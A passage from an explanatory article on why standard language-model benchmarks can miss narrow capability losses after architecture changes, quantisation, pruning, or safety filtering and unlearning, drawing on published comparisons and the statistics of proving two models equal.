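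*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten tests. But the number of factors depends on the tests, the models and the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes eight separate skills, and adding parameters did little to improve seven of them.

These correlations support the ranking of models, but they also make it harder to say what any one test measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues of construct validity in language model benchmarks, explains that a valid test should correlate with tests of similar abilities and only with those. HellaSwag easily meets the first condition, but if its scores also rise and fall with mathematics scores, it can't be measuring common sense in particular. Being in the same category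 makes only a small difference to how closely two benchmarks correlate. The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

### Why this says little about models of the same size

A correlation depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose a model's score on each test is the sum of its general ability, which all the tests share, and a separate part specific to that test. If general ability has a standard deviation of σ_g across the models and the specific part has a standard deviation of σ_e, the correlation between two tests is

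*r* = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_e²)

In a sample that runs from very small to very large models, σ_g might be 10 points and σ_e 3 points, which gives a correlation of 100/109, or 0.92. Among models of the same size, general ability varies less. σ_g might be only 2 points, and the correlation between the same tests then falls to 4/13, or 0.31.

Epoch AI points out this problem in its own data, where one benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

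Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, measured part of the effect on 19 subtasks of BBH. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve that predicts each subtask's score from the number of parameters, and correlated what the curve left unexplained. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tests, but not all of it. Kearns didn't adjust for the amount of text each model had trained on, which also varied.

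The correlation between two benchmarks can even change sign depending on which models are compared. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) compared MATH with MuSR, a reasoning test, and found a correlation of about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the positive correlation to model size. They warn that the negative one is specific to the selected group and shouldn't be read as a general trade-off between the two abilities.

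Developers often validate a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models in much the same order as a trusted older one. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) calls this practice benchmark agreement testing. Nearly any sensible test would pass with a wide enough range of models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. Perhaps a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, or perhaps developers work on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. The scores would look almost the same either way. In Epoch's data on recent models, the first component captured about half the variation. A weaker second component, only borderline significant, mostly picked out Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at agent tasks than their mathematics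 scores would suggest. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for many separate abilities.

If a single ability determined scores on all benchmarks, two models with equal HellaSwag scores would score about equally on the others too. But scores may rise together only because developers improve several abilities at once. In that case, a change to how models are usually built, such as a new architecture, compression or the removal of dangerous knowledge, could lower one ability without affecting the others.

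### Two architectures with the same scores

Most language models are Transformers. Their self-attention layers give the model direct access to every earlier token, which takes more memory as the text gets longer. Mamba, a competing design, carries forward a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token. This takes less memory for long texts, but the summary can't hold everything.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, compares a Transformer, a Mamba model and a model with the newer Mamba-2 design. Each has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The table shows their accuracy in percent. The first five tests were zero-shot, and the MMLU prompts included five solved examples.

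| Test | Transformer | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 75.6 | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| Winogrande | 69.2 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| PIQA | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.2 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.1 | 42.2 | 43.0 |
| MMLU, lettered options | 46.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| MMLU, cloze | 39.2 | 39.3 | 38.2 |

The architectures look equally good in the first five rows, but on MMLU with lettered options, the Transformer leads Mamba-2 by 17 points. In the cloze format, the lead is only one point, so the Mamba models seem to have about as much knowledge as the Transformer but hadn't yet learned the letter format.

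Waleffe and colleagues also listed the options in the prompt and scored the text of each answer instead of its letter. The Transformer got 46.6% and Mamba-2 only 30.7%, which suggests that Mamba-2 had trouble using the list itself, not just the letters. More training largely fixed this, and after 3.5 trillion tokens Mamba-2 was only 1.4 points behind the Transformer on lettered MMLU.

More training didn't fix copying. In the Phonebook task, the prompt lists invented names and phone numbers, and the model has to give the number for one of the names. The Transformer was nearly always right with lists of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest text it had trained on. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did after the longer training. Their wrong answers often had many of the right digits in the right places. Waleffe and colleagues call this "fuzzy memory",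 which is what one would expect from a summary that has to compress the whole list.

The standard battery misses this because its questions are short and rarely require a model to reproduce an arbitrary detail from far back in the text. In Bean and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of content validity, meaning the tests don't cover every important part of what they are supposed to measure.

Waleffe and colleagues then built a hybrid in which 4 of the 56 layers are self-attention layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the hybrid averaged 70.7% on the first five tests in the table, and the pure Mamba-2 model averaged 70.6%. Yet a version of the hybrid trained further on longer texts could look up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The pure model didn't get that extra training, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it failed even on phone books far shorter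 than the texts it had trained on. These five tests therefore missed a very large difference in what the two models could do with a long document.

The hybrid also beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests that Waleffe and colleagues ran, by an average of 2.65 points. On longer texts the two were about equal overall, although some tasks that require combining several documents remained difficult for the hybrid. A developer choosing between them would need both kinds of result.

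### Compressed models that keep their accuracy

Compression seems like an easier case because the smaller model is a copy of the original. The two main forms of compression are quantisation, which usually stores each parameter in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, and pruning, which deletes parameters.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues quantised Llama 2 and Yi chat models in several ways and compared their individual answers, as well as their accuracy, with those of the original models. The tests included HellaSwag, Winogrande, PIQA, LAMBADA, MMLU and both ARC sets. In most cases, accuracy stayed within 1% of the original, but many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call flips. In their main comparison of six quantisation methods, up to 13.6% of answers flipped, and only one method caused hardly any flips.

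The gains and losses are nearly equal even though, on a four-option question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer has only one way to become right. This is because models are usually less confident in their wrong answers, so a small disturbance is more likely to change them. When Llama 2 70B was right on MMLU, its top option led the next one by 0.76 in probability on average, compared with 0.43 when it was wrong.

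With one of the 4-bit methods, 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong answers changed. If the model had originally answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones would change. If about half of those 53 became right, the model would lose 30 right answers and gain 26. Accuracy would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, even though 56 answers had switched between right and wrong.

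Pruning has a similar effect. Earlier researchers had found that they could remove a model's last few layers without reducing its accuracy on standard tests. When Dutta and colleagues removed more and more layers from Llama 2 13B, the number of flips on MMLU rose almost steadily from the start, even while accuracy stayed about the same.

A flip doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, though. Many flips occur on questions where the model scored its top two answers almost equally, and two models trained identically except for the random seed also give different answers to many HellaSwag items. Dutta and colleagues accept that flips are only a warning, and that accuracy may be enough if the compressed model will do a task very similar to the test.

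They therefore also checked how well the compressed models write. On MT-Bench, Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 afterwards, depending on the method. The answers themselves were also worse. For example, when asked to begin a story with a particular sentence, the 4-bit model didn't do so. But the researchers chose the examples themselves. Llama 2 13B also scored higher with some methods than without compression, which they attributed to noise in the grading. The 70B result is fair evidence that writing can deteriorate while accuracy doesn't, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much.

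Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores closely follow general capability across different chat models. But in the compressed copies of Llama 2 70B, MT-Bench scores fell while the usual measures of capability barely moved. A correlation found across many models can therefore fail to hold when a single model is altered.

Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters before and after 4-bit quantisation. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each of the four smallest models lost, with gains shown as negative numbers.

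| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K (math) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.6 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 22.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.4 | 2.7 | 18.1 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | −2.6 |

SmolLM2's HellaSwag score fell only from 72.5% to 70.8%, while its GSM8K score fell from 49.1% to 40.2%. Part of the contrast comes from guessing, since a model that knows nothing can score 25% on HellaSwag. But SmolLM2 lost less than 4% even of its above-chance score on HellaSwag. Across all seven models, scores on mathematics in other languages fell more consistently, by 12% to 23% in the five models that could do it at all.

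These are single runs with one compression method, and the code results vary too widely to trust individually. The order of abilities from most to least damaged also differed a lot between models (an average Kendall's tau of 0.29), so a developer can't assume that an ability preserved after compression in one small model will be preserved in another.

### What it takes to show that two models are equal

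Even on a single test, a small and statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two models are equal, because the test may have had too few questions to detect a real difference. To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be negligible, then show that the true difference is smaller than that.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies a standard method from statistics, which tests separately whether the compressed model could be worse by more than the chosen margin and whether it could be better by more than that. If *d* is the share of answers that flip and *m* is the margin, the number of questions needed is

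*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

The constants correspond to a 5% error rate in each test and an 80% chance of success when the models are equal. Question difficulty doesn't appear in the formula. Only the flips matter, because questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the uncertainty.

Singh took typical flip rates from published results for compressed models. The last column of the table applies the formula to the full test.

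| Test | Typical flips | Questions needed for ±2 points | Questions in the test | Smallest margin the full test can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 | 10,042 | 0.5 points |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 14,042 | 0.8 points |
| Winogrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,267 | 2.1 points |

Winogrande has slightly too few questions to show that two models are equal to within 2 points. It would have enough for a gentle compression method but far too few for a harsh one. If the models aren't exactly equal, the number of questions needed rises for all three tests.

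Few published comparisons come close to this standard. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one test or part of a test, for models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. A median of 12% of answers flipped, more than five times the median change in accuracy of 2.2 points. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, an MMLU subject with 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and another 34 became right.

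Newer compression methods flip fewer answers. The median share of answers flipped was 13.7% for amateur-made compressed versions of models from 2023 and 4.8% for one company's compressed versions of Llama 3.1. But in roughly seven out of ten of the older comparisons and nearly eight out of ten of the newer ones, the data weren't enough to show either that the scores were within 2 points of each other or that they differed.

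Singh also examined 16 claims of "negligible" loss, or similar wording, in research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with the individual answers from the tests it relied on. Singh stresses that many of the claims may well be true, but readers can't check them.

The problem is worst when someone chooses between two compressed versions of the same model. Singh compared two popular 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to decide how to round the parameters. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the scores of two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B differed by 0.58 points, although 17.7% of answers flipped. In five of eight combinations of model and test, drawing a different sample of text changed which method scored higher.

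### Safety interventions

The same problem arises when researchers try to make a model less dangerous without making it less capable. Some filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this as a way to protect openly released models against tampering, since anyone can retrain such a model and undo a safeguard added at the end of training. Others use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. In both cases, unchanged scores on standard benchmarks are evidence against a large, general loss of ability, but much weaker evidence against a narrow one.

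A filter for dangerous biology might also remove a lot of harmless biology. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA would probably stay the same, because their questions are about everyday activities. MMLU includes biology, but its 57 subjects each make up less than 2% of the questions on average. If a strong model fell on one subject from 80% to 25%, the score expected from guessing, its overall score would drop by only about a point. A small model falling from 33% to 25% would lose only 0.14 points overall, which nobody could detect. Reporting the subjects closest to the filtered material separately would make the strong model's loss obvious, but the small model's 8-point loss would still be hard to see, because the average subject has only about 250 questions.

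A change in training data can also lower one score without lowering another. In Microsoft's experiments for phi-4, a model trained only on synthetic text did slightly better on MMLU than a comparison model but 15 points worse on TriviaQA. A safety paper that reported only MMLU would not show such a loss. None of these tests would detect that a model had become worse at copying from a long document or writing a coherent page.

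Filtering is harder to evaluate than unlearning. Unlearning alters an existing model, so researchers can count the answers that flip, as they would after compression. To test a filter, they have to train two models from scratch, and those two would disagree on many questions even if only their seeds differed. If researchers train each model only once, they can't tell the effect of the filter from ordinary variation between runs.

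Conversely, an intervention that damages a model in general may make it look safer, because a weaker model is less able to help with anything dangerous. The benchmark battery can help detect this, since a general loss large enough to explain the apparent gain in safety should lower most of the scores.

### The case for using the tests anyway

The tests are cheap and quick enough to run throughout development, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) gives this as one reason developers like them. Many published scores for small base models are also available for comparison.

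These tests also detect serious failures. In NVIDIA's comparison, one of the standard tests, MMLU with lettered options, showed a large gap between Mamba and the Transformer. A compression method that badly damages a model will usually lower its HellaSwag or ARC scores too, so a developer can spot the problem within minutes and try another method. HellaSwag is especially useful for this because its 10,042 questions are enough to show whether a compressed model scores within about half a point of the original, although the test mostly measures a feel for ordinary prose.

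No set of tests covers everything, but for models built in the usual way, scores on different tests are broadly correlated, so a few tests are a reasonable guide to the rest. They are least reliable when someone has changed a model in an unusual way, which is also when people most often claim that the model lost no capability.

Better evidence need not take much more work. The program that scores two models already has their answers, so it can count flips without extra runs, and a few lines of code can generate a phone book. For a compressed or filtered chat model, it takes more work to test long written answers and the subjects closest to whatever the developers removed, but a loss is most likely to appear there.
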